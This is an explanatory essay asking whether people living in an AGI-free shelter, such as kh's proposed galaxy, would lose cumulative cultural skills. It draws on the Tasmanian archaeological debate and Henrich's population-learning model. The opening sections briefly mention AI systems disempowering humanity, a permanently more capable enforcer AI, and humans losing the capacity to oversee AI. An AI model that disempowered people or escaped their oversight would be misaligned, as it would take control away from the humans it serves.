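# Would humans sheltered from an AI-run frontier lose cumulative cultural capacity?

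## The proposal to shelter humans, and what they might lose

Some writers expect AI systems to outpace people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, and a few have asked what should happen to humans who don't want to live with advanced AI. One proposal is a shelter, a region where people live without advanced AI while AI systems carry on science, technology and production elsewhere. The writers who propose shelters argue mostly about ethics and how to divide the universe's resources, and much less about whether the people inside could maintain the knowledge they arrived with. Human skill depends on many people learning from one another, and living in a shelter changes which people they can learn from.

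The most detailed proposal is *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a post by "kh" on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. ("Fooming" is forum slang for an AI rapidly improving itself.) kh asks anyone who lets AI development run ahead of humanity to preserve, for every person now alive, the option of moving to a galaxy with a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Nothing from the rest of the universe may affect that galaxy, and its inhabitants should probably be unable to observe what happens elsewhere. Distance might make this possible, because the expansion of the universe would hide all outside activity from a sufficiently remote galaxy, though the settlers might first have to spend a very long time in cryosleep. They would wake on a planet as much like pre-AGI Earth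 as possible, with institutions close to today's and working as well as they can with many of their former staff missing. Nobody would intervene if the settlers turned to fascism or were about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens.

Some AI would remain to enforce the ban. kh concedes in a footnote that this AI would plausibly have to stay more capable than the humans forever, so "AGI-free" means only that AI takes no other part in human life.

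The proposal leaves many details open. The ban could last 1,000 years, or 100. The settlers could get a starter set of new technologies, or textbooks that explain science and mathematics better than present ones do. AI systems might guard a democratic constitution, or answer joint requests for services. kh is wary of such extras, because each would be a large change to human life. A settlement could also be small. By kh's rough count, there are about ten reachable galaxies for each living person. Someone with just a thousandth of an equal share would control a hundredth of a galaxy, and a hundred such people could pool their shares to get a whole one. A reader replied that humanity might then fracture into a million or a billion galaxies, sorted by how much AI people want in their lives, and lose its unity. Fracturing would also determine how many people each settlement could learn from.

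kh does not expect any of this to happen, and puts the chance of people keeping such shares below 1 percent, since AI companies will in kh's view build systems that disempower humanity first. The request is mainly an exercise. Anyone inclined to trust a self-improving AI with the future should picture it carrying out one concrete, precise and humane task for trillions of years. kh also wants to rule out the view that it would be fine to replace humans with cleverer or happier beings. But there is a positive case too: even well-meaning AI, if it is capable enough, could disrupt people's lives and values so abruptly that they would no longer shape them for themselves. If people can continue human life and development in the galaxy, kh argues, the future is at least meaningfully good. That judgement assumes that the settlers can go on developing.

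A shorter LessWrong post, *Sanctuary for Humans*, instead considers how people would decide what fills the universe if AI safety succeeds. Their options might include digital minds that live equally good lives using a fraction of the resources, so a future full of them could be thousands or millions of times better, on certain assumptions about value. The post argues that living humans would judge this option poorly because they would be considering their own replacement, and it is hard to reason "with a gun pointed at your head". It proposes reserving the Earth or the Solar System for humans forever, which would set aside perhaps one star system in a septillion, so that people who know they are safe can think more clearly about the rest.

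In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) defend a related academic proposal to preserve the Earth and its surroundings for existing life and rebuild the rest of the cosmos to maximise moral value. They trace the idea through the fiction of Greg Egan and the forecasts of the roboticist Hans Moravec to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 considered setting aside the whole Milky Way. They suggest that life on Earth could continue more or less in its current form, perhaps with some improvements from the advanced technology outside, but whether it could depends on what keeps life in that form now.

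### Cumulative culture

In 2009 the designer Thomas Thwaites set out to build an electric toaster from raw materials. The Marginalian (2011) reported that the shop model Thwaites took apart cost just under £4 and had 404 parts. Thwaites cut the hundred-odd materials to five (iron, copper, nickel, mica and plastic) but still needed nine months and £1,187.54, according to Dezeen. The first attempt at iron used a chimney pot, some hair dryers, a leaf blower and a fifteenth-century method. The metal was not pure enough, so Thwaites turned to a 2001 patent on industrial smelting. In a passage quoted by Marketplace (2009), Thwaites wrote that the first attempt was roughly "the level of technology we can manage when we're acting alone". That overstates what one person can do alone, since other people had made the hair dryers and written down the method.

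Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill, such as how to make a toaster, built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce the process to four requirements. Somebody changes a way of doing things, others learn the change, it improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements add up. Researchers call this a ratchet effect, after the toothed device that turns in only one direction, because a useful innovation "tends to be retained rather than lost" (*Cumulative Culture*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). The metaphor is imperfect because a skill is retained only if each generation learns it again.

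Some researchers give the process less weight. Mesoudi and Thornton report that one school is more interested in traditions that a single person could reinvent or reconstruct. The difference matters in practice for a shelter, because a community can work out an easy technique again after forgetting it but may not be able to recover a hard one, such as refining nickel.

Copying is the simplest way to pass on a skill, but some of the skill is usually lost because most novices end up somewhat worse than the expert they copy. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) reviews a family of models, the best known of which was inspired by prehistoric Tasmania. In these models, large populations make up for the loss because a few of their many learners will match or beat the best of the previous generation, and the next learners can copy those few.

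Teaching reduces how much knowledge is lost between generations. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, note that explicit, effortful teaching goes together with complex culture. In many hunter-gatherer societies, children learn by watching, sometimes while an adult slows the action down. Compulsory schooling arrived with the Industrial Revolution. But people can only be taught so much. Most students today never meet any mathematics from after 1900 unless they take a doctorate, and longer training delays both productive work and parenthood.

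Societies overcome the limit on what one person can know by dividing knowledge among specialists. If each person can hold an amount *b* of knowledge and there are *M* fields, someone who studies every field equally reaches a depth of only *b*/*M* in each, while a specialist reaches *b* in one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues contrast a small town's only physician, who has to know many areas of medicine, with a doctor in New York, who can treat one small part of the kidney system because colleagues cover the rest.

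The price is fragility, which Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, put into a model. Take a group of *N* people who know *t* "tools", meaning separate pieces of know-how. In each time step they lose any given tool with probability $(P_{loss}/N)\,C^{t}$, where *C* is slightly above 1: small groups forget more easily, and so do groups with a lot to remember. New tools catch on at a rate of $P_{inv}\,N\beta$, where $P_{inv}$ is each person's rate of invention and *β* the average chance that an invention spreads. The stock of knowledge settles where gains equal losses:

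$$P_{inv}\,N\beta = \frac{P_{loss}}{N}\,C^{t}\,t$$

In Ben-Oren and colleagues' model, with the parameters they chose, a group of 1,000 people settles at around 2,870 tools, a group of 100 at around 350, and a group of 10 at about five, sometimes falling to none. The model treats each specialised trade as a separate group, so a hundred people split into ten trades would keep about 48 tools in total, compared with around 350 if they all learned the same things. Splitting into ten trades increases the total only above roughly 800 people, and even then makes it less steady. When a population of 800 drifted between 600 and 1,000, the total ranged from 2,140 to 2,850 tools without specialisation and from 1,520 to 3,580 with it. The figures are illustrative, and the model leaves out writing and anything the trades have in common. Still, a hundred settlers with a galaxy to themselves would be a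 very small group for a way of life that depends on specialists.

The obvious reply is that writing can preserve what people know. In *Making Cognitive Niches Explicit*, Hohol, Wołoszyn and Brożek (2021) argue that representations outside the head, such as Euclid's written geometry, help explain why some inventions spread in a form stable enough for later people to modify. kh's textbooks are meant to work in the same way. Thwaites's attempt to make iron is a small example of how written instructions may not be enough. He had a fifteenth-century method to read, but thought that a few more tries and some practice would probably have made it work.

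### The frontier outside

Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, describe three great turning points in culture: language, storage of information outside the brain, and technology that gathers and manipulates information by itself, so that humans are no longer the bottleneck in the growth of knowledge.

Here, "AI-run frontier" means the part of the world where AI systems do most new science, technology and production. By December 2026, parts of research look like this. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and found new results in cryptography. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that models built from a field's past publications can also predict which papers will be influential and which discoveries independent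 researchers will make at nearly the same time. Culture in the everyday sense is changing too, since AI agents now publish, persuade and recommend (Guilbeault et al., 2026). A community that let in outside books and films would also let in some of the frontier's work.

How much a sheltered community can learn from the frontier depends on what crosses its border. In a sealed shelter nothing crosses, as in kh's galaxy once the settlers have their starter set. In a supplied shelter goods cross but know-how does not. kh's variant in which people request services from AI systems would work this way if the machines delivered results without teaching people how to produce them, and so might the improvements that Baum and Owe imagine. A selectively connected community chooses which goods and knowledge to admit. The forum post *vision of a positive singularity* describes something similar in its scale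 of societies, which runs from modern civilisation through the Amish to uncontacted tribes. Tokugawa Japan, with its narrow licensed trade, is harder to classify.

Derex and Mesoudi separate structural barriers, where people never meet, from behavioural ones, where they meet but will not share what they know. A sealed shelter has a structural barrier, while one that receives supplies may have only a behavioural barrier, which could be removed if those outside decided to share their knowledge. The simulations they review suggest that movement between groups protects skills much as a larger population does, although very frequent contact can make groups so alike that they have little new to offer each other.

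### Losing and falling behind

Decline can be an absolute loss, where a population can no longer do something it once did, or a relative loss, where it keeps its abilities while others move ahead. If surgeons in a shelter operate as well in 2150 as surgeons did in 2026, the loss is relative, however far surgery outside has advanced. If nobody in the shelter can make an anaesthetic any more, the loss is absolute. A skill that people drop because they have found something better also counts as an absolute loss, though nobody need regret it.

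Whether the shelter is sealed or supplied from outside affects which loss people would notice. People in a sealed shelter could fall further and further behind the frontier without knowing it. In a supplied shelter, where anaesthetic keeps arriving, the last person who knew how to make it could die and no one would notice the loss until deliveries stopped.

Cumulative cultural capacity is a population's ability to keep its inherited skills and institutions and to improve on them. Skills and institutions are best considered separately, because the answers may differ. For skills, the question is whether a community would still have people who can farm, operate, build and do mathematics, and whether they would get better at it. Institutions such as courts, universities and hospitals need people in many roles at once, so they could fail even where individual skills survive. Schimmelpfennig and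 colleagues describe departments, firms and regional governments as structures that societies evolve as they grow, to coordinate large numbers of people. kh wants to carry such structures over to a planet that may lack most of the people who staffed them.

The last capacity is oversight, the ability to understand what AI systems do, judge it, and stop or change it. A relative loss of this capacity can be enough to do damage, because AI systems keep advancing while the people judging them do not. The proposal in *Sanctuary for Humans* depends on people having this ability, since its purpose is to let them decide well about everything beyond the border. kh's settlers give up any say over the outside, but they would still live under an enforcer more capable than they are. It would have to make many subtle decisions about what the ban covers, such as how far people may augment their minds with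 machinery. In the variant where AI systems also act as wardens of a democracy, kh asks what should happen if the people want to change the system, and leaves the question open.

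## Tasmania: what was lost after the land bridge flooded

Tasmania, an island about four-fifths the size of Ireland off the south-east coast of Australia, is the closest historical equivalent to a sealed shelter. People walked there during the last ice age, and the sea then cut them off from the rest of humanity for some ten thousand years. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that their descendants lost a series of valuable skills because too few people remained to learn from one another. His argument became so popular that researchers often call the loss of complex culture in shrinking populations "the Tasmanian effect", according to *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), which was written to refute it. Excavated objects support some of the supposed losses, but the evidence for others is little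 more than a comparison with the mainland.

### Settlement and isolation

Henrich dated the first settlement to about 34,000 years ago, and newer work has pushed it back. In 2024 Matthew Adeleye and colleagues published a study of two mud cores from islands in Bass Strait that were part of a land bridge between Tasmania and the mainland when sea levels were lower. Charcoal in the mud increased sharply 41,600 years ago, and the mix of pollen changed about 40,000 years ago. The team attributes both changes to people burning dense, wet forest to open it up, according to the University of Cambridge's *Emerald Swamp, Tasmania*. No humans had lived so far south before. The charcoal increase came about 2,000 years before the oldest archaeological evidence, Cosmos reported in *Fire data shifts human arrival in Tasmania back 2,000 years*, so for now the earlier settlement date depends on signs of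 burning alone.

The separation is harder to date because the sea rose slowly. According to Henrich, water first broke through between 13,500 and 12,000 years ago, leaving a crossing of about 60 km. Over the next six or seven thousand years the gap widened to about 200 km, and Tasmania shrank from 115,000 to 67,800 square kilometres. In *The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)*, which uses the island's Aboriginal name, Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues (2024) put the separation at about 14,000 years ago, but the University of Cambridge says the land bridge lasted until about 8,000 years ago. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* reports no evidence that anyone crossed the strait by boat after it flooded. The next recorded visitor was the Dutch commander Abel Tasman, who landed briefly in 1642.

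Henrich puts the population at European contact at about 4,000, a figure based on counts of bands. The historian N.J.B. Plomley identified 57 bands, assumed about 70 people in each and got 3,990. The archaeologist Rhys Jones found evidence for at least 53 bands, added more for districts that Europeans had occupied before much was written down, and estimated 3,000 to 5,000 people. In *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024) worked backwards from the 311 or more Aboriginal people alive in January 1831, estimating how many others had died, or had never been born, because of introduced disease, violence and the loss of land. Their results range from 3,848 to 12,106 depending on the assumptions. They conclude that the true number was probably higher than Jones and Plomley thought, and one of their middle estimates is close to 7,000.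 All these figures are for the population around 1800, thousands of years after the disputed losses.

### The list of losses

The Tasmanians whom Europeans met had about 24 kinds of tool. Men hunted and fought with one-piece wooden spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Across the strait, Aboriginal Australians had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including multi-pronged fishing spears, nets for birds, fish and wallabies, sewn bark canoes, string bags and ground-edge axes. Henrich lists ten things that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed", a phrase that covers both absolute and relative losses. The table sorts his list by the evidence that Tasmanians ever had each item, and adds fish as a food.

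| Item | Evidence that Tasmanians once had it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Finds at several sites, going back at least 18,000 years | Excavated |
| Fish as food | Bones in food heaps until about 3,800 years ago | Excavated, but people may not have caught the fish |
| Fish and eel traps | The mix of species among those bones | Inferred |
| Cold-weather clothing | Bone tools that look suited to making it; survival through the ice age | Inferred |
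| Fishhooks, fishing spears, barbed spears, nets, spear-throwers, boomerangs, hafted tools (tools with a separate handle) | Aboriginal people on the mainland had them | Comparison only |

The strongest evidence of loss is for bone tools. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, excavators found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old. Three thousand years later the ratio was 15 to 1, and by about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. (Henrich elsewhere dates their disappearance to 3,000 or 3,800 years ago, and Vaesen and colleagues to about 4,000.) Henrich reports that the bone tools also declined in variety and quality, which an increase in stone tools alone would not explain. No European observer mentions a bone tool, although several tried to record everything the Tasmanians made.

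The decline was slow. The last bone tools disappeared roughly 4,000 to 11,000 years after the land bridge flooded, depending on which dates are right. One version of kh's proposal would ban AGI for only 1,000 years, and a settlement that lost skills at the Tasmanian pace would lose few in that time. But it might lose them faster, since it would begin with far more specialised skills.

The evidence for warm clothing is indirect. Wear on ice-age bone tools, and the tools that mainland people used, suggest that some of the vanished tools were for making clothes. People also probably needed warm clothes to survive the coldest part of the ice age at that latitude. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore a wallaby skin slung over the shoulders and tied with scraps of skin, and rubbed grease or ochre (coloured earth) into their exposed skin, while people in southern Australia wrapped themselves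 in possum-skin cloaks. If the bone tools were used to make clothes, the loss of the tools and the loss of warm clothing may be a single loss, as Henrich suggests, and counting them separately would make the decline look broader than it was.

For the seven items in the last row, the only evidence of loss is the comparison with the mainland, which was changing too. Henrich notes that people at Bass Point, on the Australian coast to the north, kept fishing throughout but probably switched from spears to shell hooks. If they switched after the strait formed, the Tasmanians had no hooks to lose. Something similar may be true of elaborate fish traps. Disspain, Manne and Lambrides, in *There were plenty of fish in the sea*, describe the stone channels that the Gunditjmara people of western Victoria built to catch eels. These are the oldest known fish traps, and the sediment filling one channel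 is about 6,600 years old, which is later than any of the dates for the separation. The channel must be somewhat older than the sediment, so this isn't conclusive. Still, some of the gap that Europeans saw probably arose because mainlanders invented things that the isolated Tasmanians could not hear about.

Not everything declined. The Tasmanians' stone tools became smaller and finer over the same millennia, and their makers used stone from more distant sources.

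### Who caught the fish?

If the end of fish-eating was a loss, it was the most serious one on the list. Jones studied middens, the mounds of shell, bone and ash that build up where people eat, and estimated that fish supplied about 21 percent of the meat in the Tasmanian diet between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. Only seals supplied more. Wallabies came third, with a third as much as fish. Fish bones were becoming rarer by 5,000 years ago and had disappeared from sites all over the island by 3,800 years ago, though the rest of the diet hardly changed. People still ate shellfish and crustaceans, which women dived for in cold water.

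The bones also suggest how people fished. Sarah Colley identified the species at two Rocky Cape sites about 8,000 years old, and Disspain and colleagues summarise her results. Most of the bones came from fish of rocky reefs, such as wrasse, conger eel and leatherjacket, which Colley thought people had most likely caught in baited box traps. Others came from fish of bays and estuaries, such as mullet and whiting, and tidal traps would have been well suited to catching these. In a later study Colley and Jones counted about 30 species, but the species easiest to spear were missing. If this reading is correct, the Tasmanians had at least two kinds of trap and later gave up both.

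Everett Bassett proposed in 2002 that seals had caught the fish found at Rocky Cape, because the sizes and species fit the stomach contents of seals that people had killed and butchered there. If so, there was no fishing to lose and no evidence for traps. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the middens until European times, while fish bones stop. Disspain and colleagues explain that shell protects bone by making midden soil nearly neutral, so poor preservation is an unlikely reason for the missing fish bones. Bassett's theory therefore has to assume another change about 3,800 years ago, such as people starting to gut seals on the beach. That is possible, but most Australian archaeologists, by Henrich's count in 2004, accepted that the Tasmanians had once fished.

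Henrich adds that his argument doesn't depend on the answer. If Bassett is right, the Tasmanians never developed fishing rather than losing it, and Henrich finds either puzzling on an island surrounded by fish. That may be fair to his theory, but the difference matters to anyone planning a shelter, because a community that forgets how to produce its second-largest source of meat is in more danger than one that never learned a method its neighbours use.

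European visitors wrote that the Tasmanians were surprised by the size of the visitors' catches and disgusted when offered fish. They accepted bread but refused butter. Henrich thinks that people who never see anyone eat cold, slimy things tend to find them revolting, so a few generations without fishing would have been enough to remove the appetite along with the skill. If so, nobody on the island would have seen the absence of fish as a problem. Ernest Westlake, an amateur scientist, interviewed 95 Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal Tasmanians about the traditional way of life between 1908 and 1910, but none of them could have remembered the island before the British came. The historian Rebe Taylor drew attention to his papers in *The polemics of eating fish in Tasmania*.

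### Giving things up on purpose

People may also have stopped fishing because hunting other animals was a better use of their time. Harry Allen argued in 1979 that dropping fish was sensible at Tasmania's latitude, with plenty of fat seals and mutton birds to eat. Ron Vanderwal made a similar argument about clothing, since grease and ochre may have protected the skin better than furs as the climate grew colder and wetter. Jones also thought the Tasmanians had chosen to give up fish, but he thought the choice was foolish.

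Henrich objects that such explanations treat each oddity separately. A full account would have to show that every kind of bone tool, barbed spear, net and winter garment, and every way of catching fish, had become a bad idea in every part of Tasmania. If the cold maritime climate was the reason, people in similar or colder places should have given up the same things.

His test case is Tierra del Fuego, an archipelago at the southern tip of South America that lies about ten degrees further south than Tasmania and has a similar windy maritime climate. Its Ona and Yahgan peoples were also nomadic foragers who lived on seals, birds, shellfish and a large land mammal (the guanaco, in place of the wallaby). Yet they hunted with bows and arrows, slings, sealhide nets and four kinds of barbed spear, one of them a harpoon with a detachable head. They ate a lot of fish. The Yahgan had no fishhooks,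 but they lured fish to the surface with a baited line and speared or grabbed them. They used bone for awls, arrows and canoe-making. Like the Tasmanians, the Fuegians rubbed grease and ochre on themselves, but they also wore sewn capes, leggings and moccasins. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials.

The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that a cold coast makes fishing, bone tools or clothes pointless. Tasmania's own past is also evidence against it, since its people seem to have kept their warm clothes through the ice age, when the weather was worse. But the comparison does not rule out more local reasons. Seals might have been so easy to kill in Tasmania that nothing else was worth the effort, and different items could have been lost for different reasons. The Fuegians also had at least twice as many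 people and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north, as their basketry and cradles show. Henrich counts this in favour of his theory that population size and contact preserve skills, but the two places differed in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

The choice theory and the loss theory are more compatible than the literature suggests. Suppose the Tasmanians did stop fishing because hunting seals was more worthwhile. Within a couple of generations, nobody would have known how to build a fish trap, and the skill would not have come back if seals had later become scarce. Henrich makes a similar point in a note, asking why people who gave up fishing for good reasons would not have kept some know-how for lean years.

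### What the Tasmanians kept

Vaesen and colleagues dispute that there was a general decline. One of them, Richard Cosgrove, is an archaeologist who has worked on Tasmania for decades. They argue that the bone point is the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that it was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes after they stopped making bone points. They mined and processed ochre and distributed it around the island. They strung necklaces of pierced shells, held elaborate funerals, and passed on many songs, dances and creation stories, some of which colonists recorded in the 1830s. Vaesen and colleagues consider many of these skills harder to learn than making a bone point. If isolation destroys the hardest skills first, as Henrich's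 theory predicts, the baskets and canoes should have disappeared before the bone points.

This is a serious objection, and Henrich's 2004 paper does not fully answer it. The paper counts "fine bone implements" as hard to make, but his critics deny that they are. The two sides also disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts of limited use that women sometimes had to pull while swimming beside them in cold water. Neither paper reports an experiment in which novices tried to learn the crafts, so the ranking of skills by difficulty rests on judgement.

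The objection's count covers only types of artefact, so the fish bones need a separate explanation. The survival of one difficult skill shows that the Tasmanians could still teach their children complicated things after ten thousand years alone, but not that every other skill survived. It is therefore hard to argue that their culture collapsed generally, though they may have lost particular skills.

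Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues replied to the critique in 2016 with *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They defend the theory at length, mostly with models, experiments and evidence from other societies. On Tasmania, they write in the appendix only that a proper answer would need a detailed review of the evidence, which they leave for a separate paper, and that little depends on this one example. The objection about baskets and canoes therefore remains unanswered in this exchange.

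Later archaeology has made it harder to compare Tasmanians before and after the flooding. Cosgrove and colleagues report that after fifty years of systematic work, nobody has found an indisputable site in eastern Tasmania from before the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. The many ice-age finds come from the south-west. Anyone who compares ice-age Tasmanians with later ones may therefore be comparing two regions with different game and weather. The Rocky Cape bone tools are valuable partly because the whole series comes from one area.

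The same study re-examined material that Jones excavated in 1964 at a rock shelter near Oatlands and that had been in a museum since. The chemistry of the stone tools, together with new dates and animal remains, gave evidence that people in the east of the island interacted during the Holocene. This fits Henrich's assumption that the Tasmanians formed one fairly well-connected population. It also means that the group of people who could learn from one another was probably much larger than a single band of 50 or 70.

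### "A slow strangulation of the mind"

Jones drew a much darker conclusion than any of this supports. In a widely read 1977 paper, he wondered whether the Tasmanians, few and isolated for so long, had been doomed to "a slow strangulation of the mind". In *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, Taylor attributes the phrase's fame largely to *The Last Tasmanian*, a successful film that Jones narrated.

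Jones also claimed that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire. He had excavated evidence for the disappearance of fish but none for the loss of fire-making, and Taylor doubts that archaeology could settle the question. The claim depends on a handful of ambiguous written sources. Henrich mentions it only in a note, where he cites a later investigation that found at least some groups could probably light fires when Europeans arrived. The Tasmanians certainly used fire with skill, since they regularly burned the country to keep it open for game, but they could have done this with embers carried from place to place.

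Henrich also rejects Jones's idea of a strangled mind. His theory assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and it predicts the loss of particular skills that are hard to copy, while easier ones stay the same or improve. On this view, Tasmanian children were as capable as any others but had fewer experts to watch. The songs and ceremonies that Vaesen and colleagues describe are further evidence against Jones, as are the improving stone tools.

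The idea of a people already in decline was also politically useful. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart point out that low estimates of the original population can suggest that colonisation only hastened that decline. In their own reconstruction, the population held fairly steady until the British arrived, then collapsed within a generation through disease, dispossession and killing. Between 1832 and 1841, 161 people died at the mission settlement on Flinders Island, where the colonial government sent most of the survivors, and only seven babies born there lived to their first birthday. A simple toolkit did not cause these deaths. The collapse also affects the evidence, because some of the fullest descriptions of Tasmanian life date from these years, when observers were meeting the survivors of broken communities. Those observers could easily have missed skills that needed many people, or that belonged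 to people who had already died.

The film's title was wrong too, because Tasmanian Aboriginal people are alive today. Cameron, a Tasmanian Aboriginal writer related to the Pairrebeene/Trawlwoolway clan of the north-east, has spent decades correcting histories that left out her people's voices. Aboriginal rangers guided the team that took the mud cores in Bass Strait. Whatever happened 3,800 years ago, fishing is now an important part of Aboriginal law and culture in Tasmania, according to the Hobart Community Legal Service's *Other Rights and Interests*. State law recognises it as a cultural right that people can exercise without a licence.

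## Henrich's model: how a smaller population can lose skills

Henrich explains the Tasmanian losses with a short algebraic model. It applies to any group whose members learn a skill from one another, including the residents of a shelter.

### From one generation to the next

Suppose *N* people in a community make fish hooks. Each has a skill level, *z*, which could stand for the quality of their hooks or the number of tricks they know. The next *N* learners all try to copy the best hook-maker. Most end up worse than the master, but a few end up better, through luck or a good experiment.

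Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. In this model, *α* is the gap between the master's skill and the most common result among the learners, and *β* measures how widely the results scatter. The long tail raises the average result above the most common one by 0.577*β* (0.577 is Euler's constant). The average learner therefore falls short of the master by *α* − 0.577*β*, which is called the transmission error.

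The master's head start works in the other direction. If skill in the older generation follows the same kind of curve, the best of *N* people will typically be *β* ln *N* above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm, which grows by 2.3 whenever *N* grows tenfold. Write $\bar z$ for the community's average skill and $\Delta\bar z$ for its change over one generation. The head start minus the shortfall gives

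$$\Delta\bar z = \beta\ln N-(\alpha-0.577\beta) = -\alpha+\beta\,(0.577+\ln N)$$

Average skill rises if this is above zero, which requires more learners than

$$N^{*} = e^{\,\alpha/\beta-0.577}$$

With fewer learners than that, each generation is on average worse than the last.

For a given population size, the ratio *α*/*β* alone determines whether skill rises or falls. The ratio is high when learners usually fall far short of the master and by similar amounts, so few improve on the master by accident. Variation among learners helps a community because the next generation copies the lucky results and ignores the rest. At a ratio of 8, a learner's chance of outdoing the master is about one in 3,000. A group of 4,000 learners will usually include someone who does, but a group of 800 usually won't, and the next generation will then have a worse master to copy.

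*Model 9*, a programming tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, simulates the process. With *α* at 30 and *β* at 15, the threshold is 4.15 people. Average skill rises steadily with 100 learners and falls steadily with one. Either trend would continue forever, because the model has no point at which a skill is lost or can't be improved further, so it can predict the direction of change but not where a skill will end up.

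### The Tasmanian example

To apply the formula to Tasmania, Henrich needed the number of people learning a craft. He started from 4,000 inhabitants at European contact. He reduced this to 1,000 by leaving out children and assuming that only men or only women practised a given craft, then to 800 by taking off a fifth for people too old to learn anything new. Nobody knows how many learners there were before the sea rose, so this section assumes 4,000 learners for illustration, the starting point Henrich uses when he describes the effect of a fall.

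If a skill has an *α*/*β* of 8 and 4,000 learners, ln *N* is 8.29, and average skill rises by (8.29 + 0.58 − 8)*β*, or 0.87*β*, each generation. If the number of learners falls to 800, ln *N* falls to 6.68, and average skill drops by 0.74*β* each generation, which is an absolute loss. The threshold below which this skill declines is about 1,670 learners. An easier skill, with a ratio of 7, has a threshold of about 620. The same fall in learners slows its improvement from 1.87*β* to 0.26*β* a generation, which is only a relative loss.

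In the model, the hardest skills are lost first, which would explain how the Tasmanians' stone tools could improve while their bone tools disappeared. Henrich illustrates this using skills with ratios of 7 and 9. He says the harder skill would improve slowly among 4,000 learners, but by his formula it would decline, because a skill with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550 learners to hold steady.

Below the threshold, a gifted individual can restore a lost skill only briefly. Someone might reinvent a good fish hook, but the next generation would copy it badly, and within a few generations it would be gone again. Henrich uses this to explain why fishing never came back in almost four thousand years. He contrasts this explanation with bad luck, as when the only two people who make a certain spear happen to have no pupils. Chance losses should affect easy skills as well as hard ones, and people should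 sometimes recover from them.

The result is sensitive to the population estimate. One of Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's middle estimates for Tasmania, close to 7,000 people, would give about 1,400 learners by Henrich's method, and a skill with a ratio of 8 would still decline. Their highest estimate, about 12,000, would give 2,400 learners, and the same skill would improve.

In the example, skill also declines faster than the archaeological record shows. Among 800 learners, the best is 6.7*β* above the average. If the average drops by 0.74*β* a generation, then after nine generations, or roughly 225 years, the best toolmaker on the island is no better than the average one used to be. The bone tools at Rocky Cape dwindled over about 3,500 years. For a decline that slow, the ratio would have to be only just above 7.26, the highest at which 800 learners can sustain a skill. At 7.3, the same decline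 takes more than 4,000 years. Either the lost skills happened to have ratios in this narrow range, or something slowed their decline, such as tools becoming easier to copy as they became cruder. A sheltered population that fell well below the size needed to sustain a skill could lose it in a few lifetimes.

A more basic problem is that the number of learners may not have fallen much. Rising seas shrank Tasmania by about 40 percent, and if the population shrank in proportion, the hardest sustainable ratio would have fallen by only about 0.5. A larger fall requires that ice-age Tasmanians had been learning from people further north. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, accepts that his model could not explain the losses without such contact. As evidence that ideas and goods travelled widely within the island, he cites the quick spread of hunting with dogs and the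 use of fine stone from a quarry 80 km away. Krist Vaesen, in a comment on *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* by Andersson and Read (2016), objects that no Tasmanian stone or glass has turned up at mainland sites of the right age. People can learn from their neighbours without trading stone, so this does not rule out contact. But the Tasmanian explanation still depends on assuming a large fall in *N*.

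### Do people copy the best?

Henrich's model assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person, which doesn't happen in any real community. He made this assumption partly because it works against his conclusion. If a group loses a skill even when everyone learns from the best teacher, it should lose the skill sooner when people learn from worse ones. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, agreed that this was a fair way to explain losses, but warned against using the same model to explain progress, because the assumption makes improvement look too easy.

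Four years later, Vaesen and colleagues raised a different objection: a loss can't be blamed on a fall in population unless the loss is shown to depend on population. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if people copy the most common behaviour, or copy only their own parent of the same sex. If people copy at random, the link holds only over a certain range of population sizes. This is because, if nobody seeks out the best hook-maker, it makes no difference how good that hook-maker is. They also cite several field studies of small-scale societies in which parents are the main teachers.

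Henrich had considered parents in 2004. If people learn from the most skilled person a proportion *p* of the time and from their parents otherwise, his equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar z = p\,[-\alpha+\beta\,(0.577+\ln N)]$$

Learning from parents slows both gains and losses but does not change the threshold unless *p* is zero. Henrich and colleagues reply that the simulations of purely parental learning only reproduced the special case where *p* is zero.

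However, the equation makes the generous assumption that children match their parents' skill on average, which is why the average never changes when *p* is zero. If children instead fall short of their parents in the same way that other learners fall short of the master, the skill depends mainly on the people who learn from the master. If half of them do, the threshold for a ratio of 8 is between 1,670 and 3,350 learners. Heavy reliance on parents would make hard skills easier to lose, but the number of learners would still matter.

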